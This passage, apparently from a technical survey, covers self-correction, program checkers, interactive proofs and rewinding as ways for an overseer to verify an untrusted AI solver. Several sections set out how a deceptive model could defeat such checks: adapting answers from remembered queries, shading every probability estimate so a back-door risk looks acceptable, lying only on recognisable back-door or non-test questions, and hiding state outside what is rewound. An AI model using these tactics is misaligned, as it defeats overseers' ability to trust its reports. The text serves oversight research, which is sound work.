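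The two conjectures for boson sampling also remain unproved, and *The computational complexity of bosonic Lindbladian fixed points* (November 2026) assumes both. Meng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have proved a weak form of anti-concentration in *Weak Permanent Anti-Concentration for Random Gaussian Matrices in Boson Sampling*. It limits how often the permanent of a random Gaussian matrix is superexponentially smaller than its typical size.

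Fast approximation methods have moved closer to the conjectured hard case, in which the matrix entries average zero. *Approximating the Permanent of a Random Matrix with Polynomially Small Mean* (2026) covers random matrices whose average entry shrinks as an inverse power of n. Earlier methods needed an average that shrank far more slowly.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) summarizes the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. These proofs do not settle the matter, because they concern circuits that compute the permanent exactly, and approximations could be enough for a classical simulator.

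The difference between exact and approximate answers is especially clear when an experiment loses photons. Mhiri (2026), in *Polynomial-time classical simulation of boson and fermion sampling under thermal loss*, gives a fast classical method for sampling the outcomes approximately, which works for any fixed loss rate above zero and for most random networks. But *Boson sampling is fragile to loss* (2026) notes that when noise is below a certain level, computing the probabilities of one form of boson sampling to exponentially small error is still #P-hard on average.

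### When a shifted question is no longer typical

The interval from 0 to Δ has to be short because adding even a little of W changes the distribution of the matrix. The same difficulty arises throughout arithmetic on real numbers. There is no uniform distribution over all the real numbers, just as there is none over all the integers, and on a bounded interval a shift can move the query outside. If x is 100 and r is a random whole number from -100 to 100, nearly half of the queries x + r are above 100, and the solver's error rate over the original range doesn't limit its error rate there.

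Shifting a Gaussian distribution leaves every query possible but changes the probabilities. Suppose a solver is wrong on every input above 1.5 and right everywhere else. Its error rate is 6.7% on questions drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An overseer who wants f(3) and asks about 3 + r, with r drawn from the same distribution, will get a wrong answer 93% of the time. For f(0.1), the figure is only 8.1%, because such a small shift hardly changes the distribution.

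One remedy is to test the solver on a wider range than the overseer needs to correct. If x is between -100 and 100 and r is a random whole number between -400 and 400, then x + r falls outside the range -400 to 400 less than one eighth of the time. The solver must be accurate over this whole wider range.

Alternatively, the overseer can correct the function only near the center of the distribution and extend the result outward. For a linear function, f(3) is 30 times f(0.1), so the overseer can correct the solver at 0.1 and multiply by 30. This loses no accuracy if the answers are exact, but if they are only correct to within δ, the error can grow from 2δ to 60δ. For a polynomial, the overseer has to extrapolate from several corrected points near the center, and the error grows much more when the degree is high.

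### How a nearly linear function is close to a linear one

Gemmell and colleagues began the study of approximate self-testing and self-correction in 1991. According to *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, by Kiwi, Magniez and Santha, the 1991 work covered linear functions, logarithms and floating-point exponentiation. Gemmell and colleagues allowed the same absolute error on every input and assumed that adding two valid inputs always gives another valid input.

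Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld (1996), in *Approximate Checking of Polynomials and Functional Equations*, removed the second assumption. They showed how to test programs that compute linear functions, polynomials and functions with an addition theorem when the inputs are limited to a bounded range of evenly spaced fractions. An addition theorem is a rule that gives f(x + y) from f(x) and f(y), such as eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣeʸ. They also introduced the median in place of the majority.

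The approximate linearity test accepts a pair x and y if P(x + y) is within some margin β of P(x) + P(y). A solver that is always within δ of a linear function passes every time if β is 3δ. Conversely, a solver that nearly always passes is close to a linear function. The proof of this again builds a corrected function g, this time from medians, but g satisfies the linearity equation only approximately, so the proof needs a further step.

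That step answers Stanisław Ulam's question of whether a function that nearly satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) must be close to one that satisfies it exactly. Donald Hyers proved in 1941 that it must. Suppose h(x + y) is within β of h(x) + h(y) for all x and y. Setting y = x and dividing by 2 shows that h(2x)/2 is within β/2 of h(x). In the same way, h(4x)/4 is within β/4 of h(2x)/2, and so on. These distances add up to at most β/2 + β/4 + β/8 + … = β, so the sequence converges to a value T(x) within β of h(x). After m doublings, h(2ᵐx)/2ᵐ satisfies the equation to within β/2ᵐ. This error shrinks to zero as m grows, so T satisfies the equation exactly. Results of this kind are now known as Hyers-Ulam stability.

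Repeated doubling soon takes the input outside a bounded range. Kiwi and colleagues therefore extend the function g beyond the range's upper end n by adding g(n) for each further n, so the value at n + 3, for example, is g(n) + g(3). The doubling argument then gives the straight line through the origin and the point (n, g(n)), and g stays within 2β of that line.

The guarantee for a program is loose. By Kiwi and colleagues' theorem, if at most one check in 6,400 misses by more than β, the program is within 34β of a linear function on at least 99% of the inputs from -n to n. The checks use inputs from a range four times as wide. An overseer that wants to accept solvers that are always within 0.01 of a linear function sets β to 0.03, but a solver that passes could be off by about 1, a hundred times the original margin.

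### Errors that grow with the numbers

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so its errors are larger for larger numbers. A small fixed margin would reject good programs for their errors on large inputs, and a large one would accept bad errors on small inputs. Kiwi and colleagues allow the margin to grow in proportion to |x|ᵖ for any p below 1. Their stability theorem multiplies the margin by a constant that is 2 at p = 0, about 4 at p = 0.5 and about 21 at p = 0.9, and that grows without limit as p approaches 1. The theorem for programs is also weaker when margins grow, because the fraction of bad inputs is then at most proportional to the square root of the failure rate rather than to the failure rate itself.

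The ordinary linearity test fails at p = 1. The function f(x) = x log₂(x + 1), extended symmetrically to negative numbers, always satisfies the linearity equation to within |x| + |y|. But the ratio f(x)/x rises from 1 at x = 1 to 10 at x = 1,023 and keeps growing, so no linear function stays close to f over a long range.

Magniez solves this in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error* by changing the test. When x is small, the overseer doubles it until its size is at least n/2. If this takes k doublings, the overseer then checks whether P(2ᵏx + y) is close to 2ᵏP(x) + P(y). This compares the program's behavior on small and large numbers. For the function above with n = 1,024, x = 1 and y = 512, the two sides differ by about 5,120, while a margin of 1 × |x| in P(x) scales up to only 512.

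If a program fails at most a fraction q of these checks, and q is below 1/512, its output is within 137θ|x| of a linear function on all but a fraction 32q of the inputs. Here θ|x| is the margin before doubling. Magniez uses this test to build a self-tester for relative error, which is error as a proportion of the correct answer.

### Testing functions of real numbers

In 2020, Noah Fleming and Yuichi Yoshida gave a linearity tester for functions of any number of real variables. The overseer can run it by drawing samples from the distribution of questions that matter, without knowing the distribution itself. The overseer uses Gaussian queries to correct the solver's answers near the origin, scales the results up, and compares these corrected values with the solver's direct answers to the sampled questions. This gives an estimate of the solver's error rate on the questions users ask.

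*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) extends this to polynomials of degree d. Its corrector uses the same binomial weights as before near the origin and interpolates from there to distant points. The method detects a solver that differs from every such polynomial on a fraction ε of questions, using a number of queries proportional to d⁵ + (d²/ε) log(1/ε). The function must be bounded near the origin, because some very irregular functions satisfy the linearity equation exactly without being linear.

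When answers are only approximate, the same tester needs very precise solvers. Even for a fixed degree, the number of accurate binary digits it requires grows as a power of the number of variables. Testing only whether f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) requires far fewer digits, about the logarithm of the number of variables.

In *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024) removed the log(1/ε) factor for both linear functions and polynomials. Fleming and Yoshida had used extra queries to make all the corrected values reliable at once. Arora, Kelman and Meir point out that the tester needs to compare only one wrong answer with a good corrected value to catch a bad solver. It can therefore use corrected values that take fewer queries but are often wrong, and a linear solver still always passes. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) applies similar methods, with approximate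 answers and a weighted median, to linear functions of a few variables and polynomials with few terms.

### Probabilities and other graded answers

An AI model's probability estimates are approximate answers too. Suppose an overseer wants the chance that a piece of code contains a back door. It could add the model's estimates of two chances: that the code has a back door and uses the network, and that it has a back door and doesn't use the network. If each estimate is within two percentage points of the truth, the sum is within four. That may be good enough if the true chance is 50%, but it is nearly useless if the true chance is 1%. A rule that extrapolated a polynomial of degree 20 would need estimates accurate to eight or nine decimal places, and nobody can estimate the chance of a back door so precisely.

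Taking the median protects the overseer from a few large lies, but not from small lies in every answer. The model can tell these small lies without knowing which question matters. If it lowers every estimate by two percentage points, each answer stays within the accepted margin, but the sum of two estimates is four points too low. Suppose a company will use the code only if the chance of a back door is below 1%, and the true chance is 4.5%. If the two parts are 2.5% and 2%, the model reports 0.5% and 0%, the overseer's total is 0.5%, and the company uses the code. To prevent this with a two-part sum, the overseer needs the error in each estimate to be less than half the difference between the true chance and the company's limit.

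## Keeping the solver from adapting its answers

The guarantees so far, for both exact and approximate answers, rely on the fixed-solver assumption that the solver's answer to a question does not depend on what else the overseer asks. A chat model does not satisfy this assumption because it reads the whole conversation before each answer.

### How memory defeats the corrector

Suppose again that f(x) = 3x modulo 11 and the overseer wants f(4), which is 1. This time the solver remembers earlier questions and lies to make f(4) appear to be 5. The overseer draws r = 6 and asks about 10, and the solver correctly answers 8. When the overseer then asks about 6, the solver subtracts 6 from 10, finds that x is 4, and answers 3 instead of 7. The vote is 8 - 3 = 5. If the overseer next draws r = 2, the solver correctly answers 7 when asked about 6, then answers 2 instead of 6 when asked about 2. The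 vote is 5 again, and it will be 5 in every round, so further rounds only make the overseer more confident in the false answer.

In the proof for the linear corrector, r is uniformly random, so the solver is wrong about it with probability ε. That step assumes the solver gets a fixed set of questions wrong. This solver has no such set, since it answered 3 for the number 6 in one round and 7 in the next. In a large group, random questions almost never repeat, so the overseer would not notice the inconsistency.

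Measuring the error rate doesn't expose this solver either. If an examiner asks each question in a separate conversation, the solver gets every one right. In a large group it would also pass the linearity test within a single conversation, because it lies only when two questions differ by its target x, and the random questions in a test almost never do.

Shuffling the questions does not help much. Suppose the overseer sends all 100 questions for 50 votes together, in random order. The solver can subtract every question from every other. In a large group, x and its negative each appear 50 times among the differences, and hardly any other difference appears more than twice.

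In *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues describe a further leak in reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers. Such a reduction has to hide x only when the answers are right, so a wrong answer can lead the overseer to send a later query that by itself reveals something about x. Some functions have only this multi-round kind of random self-reduction.

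Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld addressed the problem of programs that adapt their answers in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989), a year before their conference paper on self-correction.

### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had introduced the program checker, which uses further queries to the same solver to judge its answer to one question x. *Class Description*, from an online catalog of complexity classes, gives the two conditions that an efficient randomized checker must meet:

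- if the solver is right on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if the solver's answer to x is wrong, the checker accepts with probability at most 1/3.

If the solver is right about x but wrong about something else, the checker may accept or reject. Repeating the check makes both kinds of error as rare as the overseer wants. Unlike a corrector, a checker needs no limit on the solver's error rate, but it cannot replace the wrong answers it rejects.

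Graph isomorphism is a standard example. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the overseer asks whether graphs G and H are isomorphic, and the solver says yes. The checker then uses the solver to find the renumbering. It attaches a distinctive marker to point 1 of G, tries the same marker on each point of H, and asks each time whether the marked graphs are isomorphic. When the solver says yes, the checker keeps that match and moves on to point 2 with a different marker. For graphs with 20 points, this takes at most 210 questions. Finally, the checker compares the two graphs line by line under the renumbering and rejects if they don't match, so a false "yes" can never pass, because no correct renumbering exists.

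If the solver reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, renumbers its vertices at random, and asks the solver whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct solver answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are isomorphic, the solver can't tell which graph the checker picked, so its answer has only a one-half chance of matching the pick.

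For example, let G be the path 1–2–3–4 and H the path 2–4–1–3, and suppose the solver wrongly says they are not isomorphic. A path on four points has 12 distinct numberings, and the checker is equally likely to produce any of them whichever graph it picked. The solver's answer therefore matches the coin with probability one half, and a false "no" passes 20 rounds with probability about one in a million.

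This checker catches even a solver that remembers every question, because the questions contain no information about the coin. Other checkers rely on the solver being fixed. For example, an overseer can build a checker for linear functions by running the self-tester and then comparing the solver's direct answer for x with the corrected one. A solver with memory could defeat this checker by answering 5 when asked for f(4) directly and then making every vote come out to 5.

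### Provers restricted to a fixed function

Blum and Kannan related checkers to interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In an ordinary interactive proof, a dishonest prover can adapt each answer to everything the verifier has sent so far. Blum and Kannan defined a variant, the function-restricted interactive proof, which limits both honest and dishonest provers. According to Bellare and Goldwasser's *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1994), an honest prover may do only fast computation, with the help of a black box that answers the yes-or-no question f. A dishonest prover may give any answers, but its answer to each message cannot depend on earlier messages.

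Blum and Kannan proved that a yes-or-no problem has a checker exactly when it has function-restricted proofs for both its "yes" and its "no" answers. To build a checker from the proofs, the overseer asks the solver about x, then runs the proof for the answer it gets, with the solver as the prover. A solver that is right everywhere can play the honest prover, since that role requires only computing f. A solver that is wrong about x is still a fixed function, so it is one of the dishonest provers that the proof must withstand. To build the proofs from a checker, the verifier asks the prover about x and runs the checker on the reply, with the prover in place of the solver.

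Another way to limit a dishonest prover is to use several provers who cannot communicate. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but each then sees only its own questions.

| Kind of proof | An honest prover may use | A dishonest prover's answer may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interactive proof | any amount of computation | all earlier messages |
| Function-restricted proof | fast computation and answers to f | the current question only |
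| Several isolated provers | any amount of computation | a shared plan and the prover's own earlier questions |

Two isolated provers can replace a single prover restricted to acting as a function. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then asks the second one of them, chosen at random, and rejects if the answers differ. The second prover doesn't see the other questions, so if the first adapts its answers to them, it risks contradicting the second.

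Limiting the honest prover to computing f can make proofs harder to find. Bellare and Goldwasser discuss quadratic residues, the numbers that leave the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by a given modulus. A prover that can only recognize residues can still prove that x is not one. The verifier tosses a coin and sends either a random square or x times a random square, and the prover says which it received. But in 1994, every known proof that x is a residue for a general modulus needed a prover that could do more, such as factor the modulus. Recognizing residues is enough if the modulus has a fixed number of prime factors, such as the two in Goldwasser and Micali's cipher.

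Bellare and Goldwasser prove that some problems in NP have no checker, assuming that randomized programs running in doubly exponential time cannot solve every problem that nondeterministic programs can solve in the same time.

### Using isolated copies

The overseer can apply the same idea to the linear corrector by running two copies of the solver on separate machines and sending x + r to one and r to the other. Each copy receives a series of independent, uniformly random questions, so neither can infer anything about x, even if it remembers every round. The copies can be identical and have the same false account prepared, as long as neither can see the other's questions.

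A copy with memory might also answer its first thousand questions correctly, while the overseer is measuring its error rate, and answer wrongly after that. To prevent this, the overseer can mix the test questions in with the real ones.

In *On Black-Box Verifiable Outsourcing*, Agarwal, Alamati and colleagues combine both precautions for a client that sends a large batch of questions to an untrusted server. When the random self-reduction uses only one query, the client randomizes each question many times, shuffles all the results together, and checks a random sample of the answers against a slow program it trusts. If those answers match, the client takes the majority answer for each original question. When the reduction uses several queries, the client sends each to a different server.

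A client with only one server can encrypt each query under a separate key. This requires homomorphic encryption, which lets the server compute on data it cannot read and return an encrypted answer. The server then cannot tell which queries belong together, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds. Unlike the guarantee for isolated servers, this one depends on the server being unable to break the encryption.

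### Restoring a saved state

An overseer that controls the machine running a model has the simpler option of saving the model's state, asking a question, restoring the saved state and asking the next one. Guan, Kalai and colleagues based a new kind of proof, the rewindable interactive proof, on this method in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026).

To use the linear corrector, the overseer restores the model to the same saved state before each query, so when the model receives r, it has no record of x + r. The model then acts as a fixed function of the question, apart from any random choices it makes. If the model retains nothing except the conversation, starting a new conversation for each question has the same effect. The overseer should also measure the error rate from that saved state, because the model might behave differently when started from a different state.

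Guan and colleagues also let the overseer return to a point partway through an exchange. An answer can then depend on the messages up to that point, but not on anything the overseer asked after it. This is useful when the model must commit to a long written record before the overseer reads parts of it. The overseer saves the state after the model commits and returns to it before reading each entry, so the model cannot adjust one entry to fit what the overseer has already read.

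Rewinding can replace isolated provers without any loss. The overseer runs each prover's part of the exchange on the same model and rewinds the model between parts. Replacing a rewindable prover with two isolated ones weakens the guarantee, because the second prover checks only one question. Suppose a rewindable proof uses 100 questions and accepts a false claim at most one third of the time. With two provers, Guan and colleagues' bound on that error rate is 99.3%. To guarantee an error rate below 1%, the overseer would need 689 repetitions with two provers, compared with five using rewinding.

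### Checking a computation that uses human judgment

Guan and colleagues use rewinding to check long computations that consult an oracle, a black box such as a human expert or a database. In their example, a language model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. Checking every judgment with an expert would be too expensive. No proof system can keep the number of checks small for every computation with an oracle, so they consider only robust ones. A computation is ε-robust on an input if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. This ε is different from the solver's error rate.

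For example, suppose a computation asks an expert 1,000 questions and outputs "yes" if more than half of the answers are yes. If 800 are yes, the output changes only if at least 300 answers change, so ε is just under 0.3.

The proof that the claimed output is right proceeds in three steps:

1. The model writes down every oracle answer and every step of the computation, and encodes this record so that any two valid records differ in many places. It keeps the record instead of sending it.
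2. The overseer reads a few entries, rewinding before each one, to check that the record describes a valid computation with the claimed output.
3. The overseer picks oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers with the model's help, and asks the oracle the same questions.

By robustness, a valid record that leads to a false output must contain false answers to more than a fraction ε of the oracle questions. The overseer therefore has a good chance of finding a false answer in a sample of about 1.8/ε questions, or six when ε is 0.3.

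The theorem covers circuits of logic gates and oracle gates, where each oracle question is short compared with the circuit. An honest prover always convinces the overseer, and a dishonest one convinces it of a false output at most one third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Thirteen runs, each from the same saved state, reduce that chance to less than one in a million. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the overseer's running time is proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the whole computation. The overseer must also process the circuit once in advance, which takes about as long as reading it, but can then check any number of inputs.

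The robustness requirement excludes some of the questions that matter most for safety. Suppose a computation asks an expert about each of a million lines of code and reports whether any line contains a back door. If exactly one does, changing one answer changes the output. The theorem then doesn't reduce the overseer's work, because the overseer has to ask the expert about all million lines.

### Experiments with rewinding

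Guan and colleagues measured the resources their method needs on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels, with about 59% accuracy. Each circuit ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one picture and checked whether a majority of the predictions matched a proposed digit. The circuits had from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶) oracle gates.

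The overseer needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every circuit size, because the circuits' robustness stayed at about 0.3. Its chance of accepting a false output was below one in a trillion. At the smallest size, the overseer took about 7,000 times as long as running the circuit directly. It became faster than running the circuit at about seven million gates, and at the largest size it took one eighth of the time. For the larger circuits, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the circuit directly.

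These times probably understate the possible savings, because the experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table. If each oracle query required running a large model or asking a person, the overseer would save time even on much smaller circuits.

The test was easy in other ways too. Guan and colleagues chose 50 pictures whose smallest circuits were already robust. They acknowledge that an overseer could estimate a majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. The method is needed for computations that process the oracle's answers further or use them to choose later questions, and these circuits do neither. The prover was ordinary software, so the experiment measured how much work the proof takes, not how a trained model behaves. Guan and colleagues also assumed that saving and restoring state takes no work, but restoring a real model means copying its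 state before every query.

In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with cryptography in Flock, a fast proof system for ordinary computations. Flock uses a cryptographic hash function to stop the prover from changing its record later. When they replaced the hash function with rewinding, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from a lower security setting, which was possible because a rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run, while a dishonest prover in Flock can search offline for a false proof that happens to pass.

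Avoiding cryptography also means that the guarantee does not rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues write that AI is bringing such assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results on the exponential time hypothesis, and a preprint that, assuming those results hold, derives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which is used in cryptography.

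### What rewinding does not remove

A deployed model may remember earlier questions, choose its words at random, and behave differently depending on what a question looks like. Rewinding removes only the memory, and Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the model has access to storage that the overseer doesn't rewind. If the model can save x + r to a file on another machine and read the file when it receives r, it can defeat the corrector as before. It could do the same with a tool that keeps a log, or with another model that it can send messages to.

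A model that samples its words randomly may answer the same question differently after a restore. This does little harm if the random choices are independent across queries. The error rate is then an average over both the random questions and the model's random choices, and the corrector's bounds still hold.

Random choices that affect many answers at once are more dangerous. Suppose a model draws one random number at the start of each session and, in 1% of sessions, gives answers that all fit the same false function. Its average error rate is 1%, but every vote in those sessions is wrong, so adding votes cannot reduce the chance of a false result below 1%. The overseer can avoid this problem by saving the model's state after the draw and testing the model from that state. Guan and colleagues require the saved state to include the model's source of randomness. If a random number generator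 kept running instead of returning to its saved position, its new position could carry information about earlier questions.

A fixed function can still treat some questions differently from others. Suppose a model lies whenever a question concerns back doors, and such questions make up 0.1% of the total. An overseer might word one of them in 50 different ways and rewind the model before each. The model could give the same false answer all 50 times without any memory, because every version is visibly about a back door. The linear corrector avoids this because x + r has the same distribution whatever x is, so the query reveals nothing about x. Rewinding cannot give a question that property. Rewinding also doesn't help if the overseer's test questions look different from real ones, since a fixed function can be right on everything that looks like a test and wrong on everything else.

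## From correcting the permanent to interactive proofs for all of PSPACE

Rewinding works only if the overseer controls the machine the solver runs on. Without that control, an overseer can still check a claimed value of the permanent by questioning a prover that remembers every question, has unlimited computing power and may lie in any answer. Like other program checkers, this method needs no limit on the error rate, but it can only reject a false claim, not correct it.

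### December 1989

Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* tells the history partly as a fable. King Arthur orders Merlin to seat 150 knights at a round table so that no two neighbors fight. If such a seating exists, Merlin can show it to the king. If none exists, Merlin knows of no short way to prove it, and Arthur has no time to check every arrangement. The class coNP consists of claims like this one, that an instance of an NP problem has no solution.

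Before December 1989, most theorists believed that no single prover could convince an efficient overseer of every such claim. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which no single prover can do so. Groups of isolated provers also cannot do this relative to the same oracle.

On November 27, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that isolated provers could nevertheless prove the value of a permanent. According to Babai, Lipton's corrector helped guide Nisan's approach. The corrector needs a fixed function, and an overseer can hold isolated provers to one. Seinosuke Toda had recently shown that the permanent is at least as hard as the whole polynomial hierarchy, which includes coNP. Nisan's result therefore went against what the oracle had suggested about isolated provers, so the oracle was no longer a good reason to give up on a single prover.

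Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan had a protocol for one prover by December 11 and announced it two days later. Babai estimates that more than a dozen people then raced to extend it, knowing that the first to e-mail a result would win. On December 26, Adi Shamir announced by e-mail that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By January 17, 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund had proved that isolated provers can handle an even larger class, problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

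### Checking a claimed permanent

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, work modulo a prime p. The overseer keeps a list of claims, each of which gives a value for the permanent of one matrix. At first the list contains only the prover's claim about A. The overseer then repeats these steps:

1. If the list has one claim, about an r by r matrix, ask for the permanents of its r minors, the smaller matrices left after deleting the first row and one column. Multiply each answer by the deleted entry of the first row and check that the products add up to the claimed value. Replace the claim with the r new ones.
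2. If the list has several claims, take two of them, about matrices C and D. Ask for the polynomial g(t) that gives the permanent of C + t(D - C), and check that g(0) and g(1) match the two claims. Then draw a random t from the field, and replace both claims with the single claim that C + t(D - C) has permanent g(t).
3. When the only remaining claim is about a 1 by 1 matrix, compare it with the matrix's entry.

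An honest prover always passes. If the claim about A is false, at least one claim about a minor is also false, because the true values would add up to the true permanent. When the overseer joins two claims and either is false, g cannot be the true polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most r agree at no more than r points, so for r by r matrices the new claim is true with probability at most r/p. Unless one of these random draws makes the new claim true, the prover ends up with a false claim about a single number the overseer can see.

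A 100 by 100 matrix requires 4,950 joins. The chances of a lucky draw add up to at most 328,350/p, and Lund and colleagues use the simpler bound n³/p, or 1,000,000/p. For matrices of 0s and 1s, they choose a prime p larger than n!, so the remainder determines the permanent exactly. The chance of accepting a false claim is then less than 10⁻¹⁵¹. The prover sends about 338,000 numbers, and the overseer needs roughly 25 million multiplications to build the joined matrices. Computing the permanent directly would take more than 10³² steps.

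Most of the rounds come from joining matrices two at a time. Babai suggested passing a curve through all the minors at once, which reduces the 4,950 joins to 99 but raises the polynomials' degree.

### A false claim modulo 11

The matrix A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] has permanent 10. Suppose the prover claims it is 9, with arithmetic done modulo 11. The minors along the first row are 4 and 3, and the overseer checks that the prover's value for the first plus twice its value for the second equals 9. If the prover gives the correct value 4 for the first minor, it must give 8 instead of 3 for the second, since 4 + 2 × 8 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11.

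The line through the two minors is 4 + t(3 - 4), so the true polynomial is 4 - t. The prover's polynomial has to equal 4 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1, which makes it 4 + 4t. The two polynomials agree only at t = 0, one of the eleven possible draws. If the overseer draws t = 5, the matrix is 4 - 5 = -1, which is 10 modulo 11, while the prover's polynomial gives 24, which is 2 modulo 11. The overseer sees that the values differ and rejects the claim.

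Other lies are no more likely to succeed. If the prover claimed 0 and 10 for the minors, for example, its polynomial would be 10t, which does not agree with the true one at any t.

The overseer must keep t secret until the prover has committed to its answers. If the prover knew that t would be 5, it could claim 7 and 1 for the minors. These pass the sum check, because 7 + 2 × 1 = 9, and they give the polynomial 7 + 5t, which equals the true value, 10, at t = 5. The prover's memory does no harm, because nothing it has seen helps it predict the next random draw.

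### The solver as its own prover

In the permanent protocol, an honest prover only has to compute permanents. Instead of sending the polynomial g, it can send the values of g at enough points for the overseer to interpolate it. A solver for permanents can therefore act as the prover, so the permanent has a program checker.

Babai describes how to combine the checker with Lipton's corrector. The overseer has the solver compute the permanents of random matrices and uses the protocol to check each answer. If nearly all the answers pass, the overseer can conclude the error rate is low and then use the corrector on any matrix. The overseer doesn't need an outside source of correct permanents for large matrices, since each check ends at a 1 by 1 matrix.

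Shamir's protocol similarly gives checkers for the hardest problems in PSPACE. In 1990, Babai listed whether NP-complete problems have checkers as an open question. A solver for an NP-complete problem might always be right about whether a solution exists and still be unable to prove that there is none, because the known proof requires the solver to count solutions.

### Sum-check

An overseer can also count the ways to make a logical formula true without using permanents. The overseer writes true as 1 and false as 0 and turns the formula into a polynomial, a step called arithmetization. "Not x" becomes 1 - x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y - xy. The polynomial matches the formula when every variable is 0 or 1, but it also has values at other elements of the field, where the formula is undefined. The number of ways to make the formula true is the sum of the polynomial over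 all combinations of 0s and 1s.

The sum-check protocol verifies that sum one variable at a time. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable, which should equal the formula's polynomial summed over all the other variables. The overseer checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, replaces the variable with a random field element, and continues with the next variable. When no variables are left, the overseer evaluates the formula's polynomial at the random point and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

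For "x or y", the true count is 3, and the sum over y is 1 + x. Suppose the prover claims 4, again modulo 11, and sends 1 + 2x, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3. The overseer draws x = 5, where the prover's polynomial gives 11, which is 0 modulo 11, and the true value is 6. The prover must now send a polynomial in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. It sends 5 + y, while the true polynomial is 5 - 4y. The overseer draws y = 3, where the prover's polynomial gives 8. The overseer calculates the true value, 5 + 3 - 15 = -7, which is 4 modulo 11, and rejects. At each draw, the prover had a one in eleven chance of escaping detection.

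For a formula of length n with k variables, Babai bounds the chance of accepting a false count by nk/N, where N is the number of values the overseer draws from. A formula of length 20,000 with 1,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, so the overseer needs a field with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ elements to determine the count exactly. The chance of error is then below 10⁻²⁹³.

### Formulas with "for every" and "there exists"

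*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) extended the method to quantified formulas, such as "for every y there is an x such that exactly one of them is true". Deciding whether such formulas are true is complete for PSPACE. Each formula resembles a game in which one player picks the "for every" variables to make the formula false, and the other picks the "there exists" variables to make it true.

"For every y" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1. "There exists an x" becomes 1 - (1 - P(0))(1 - P(1)), where P(0) and P(1) are the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1. In the example, "exactly one of x and y is true" becomes x + y - 2xy. Its values are y at x = 0 and 1 - y at x = 1, so "there exists an x" gives 1 - y + y². This is 1 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so the product is 1 and the formula is true. If the quantifiers are in the other order, "for every y" gives x - x², which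 is 0 at both values of x, so that formula is false.

The example also shows the main difficulty. The polynomial had degree 1 in y before the quantifier over x and degree 2 after it. Each further quantifier can double the degree again, and after 100 of them the prover could not write the polynomial down. Shamir avoided this by renaming variables so that the degree in any one variable doubles only a few times.

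Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, presents a simpler solution by Alexander Shen. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1. The polynomial 1 - y + y² becomes 1 - y + y, which is 1. The overseer needs the prover's help to do this because it never sees the whole polynomial. The prover sends the unreduced polynomial in one variable. The overseer draws a straight line through its values at 0 and 1, checks that the line agrees with the current claim, and continues from a new random point on the unreduced polynomial.

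For a formula with n variables and m clauses of three variables each, Katz bounds the chance of accepting a false claim by (3mn + n²)/q, where the prime q is the size of the field. With 100 variables, 400 clauses and a prime near 10¹⁸, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds and the bound is less than one in a trillion.

No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with one prover. A computer can work through the tree of possible conversations in any such protocol, one branch at a time, and find the best chance any prover has of convincing the overseer. This may take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory. So IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, is exactly PSPACE.

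### What an honest prover must be able to do

Soundness, the guarantee against false claims, holds however powerful the prover is. But an overseer also needs a prover that can prove true claims, which may take enormous computing power in these protocols. For the 100 by 100 permanent, the honest prover has to compute thousands of permanents of nearly the same size. An honest AI model that had found the right value but couldn't compute these other permanents could fail to convince the overseer.

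Doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the overseer runs much faster still, are more useful for AI oversight. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) builds on a proof of this kind by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. That proof works for ordinary computations, and the overseer's time depends mainly on the length of the input and the computation's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. The overseer can therefore check a wide but shallow computation quickly.

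### When the computation consults a person

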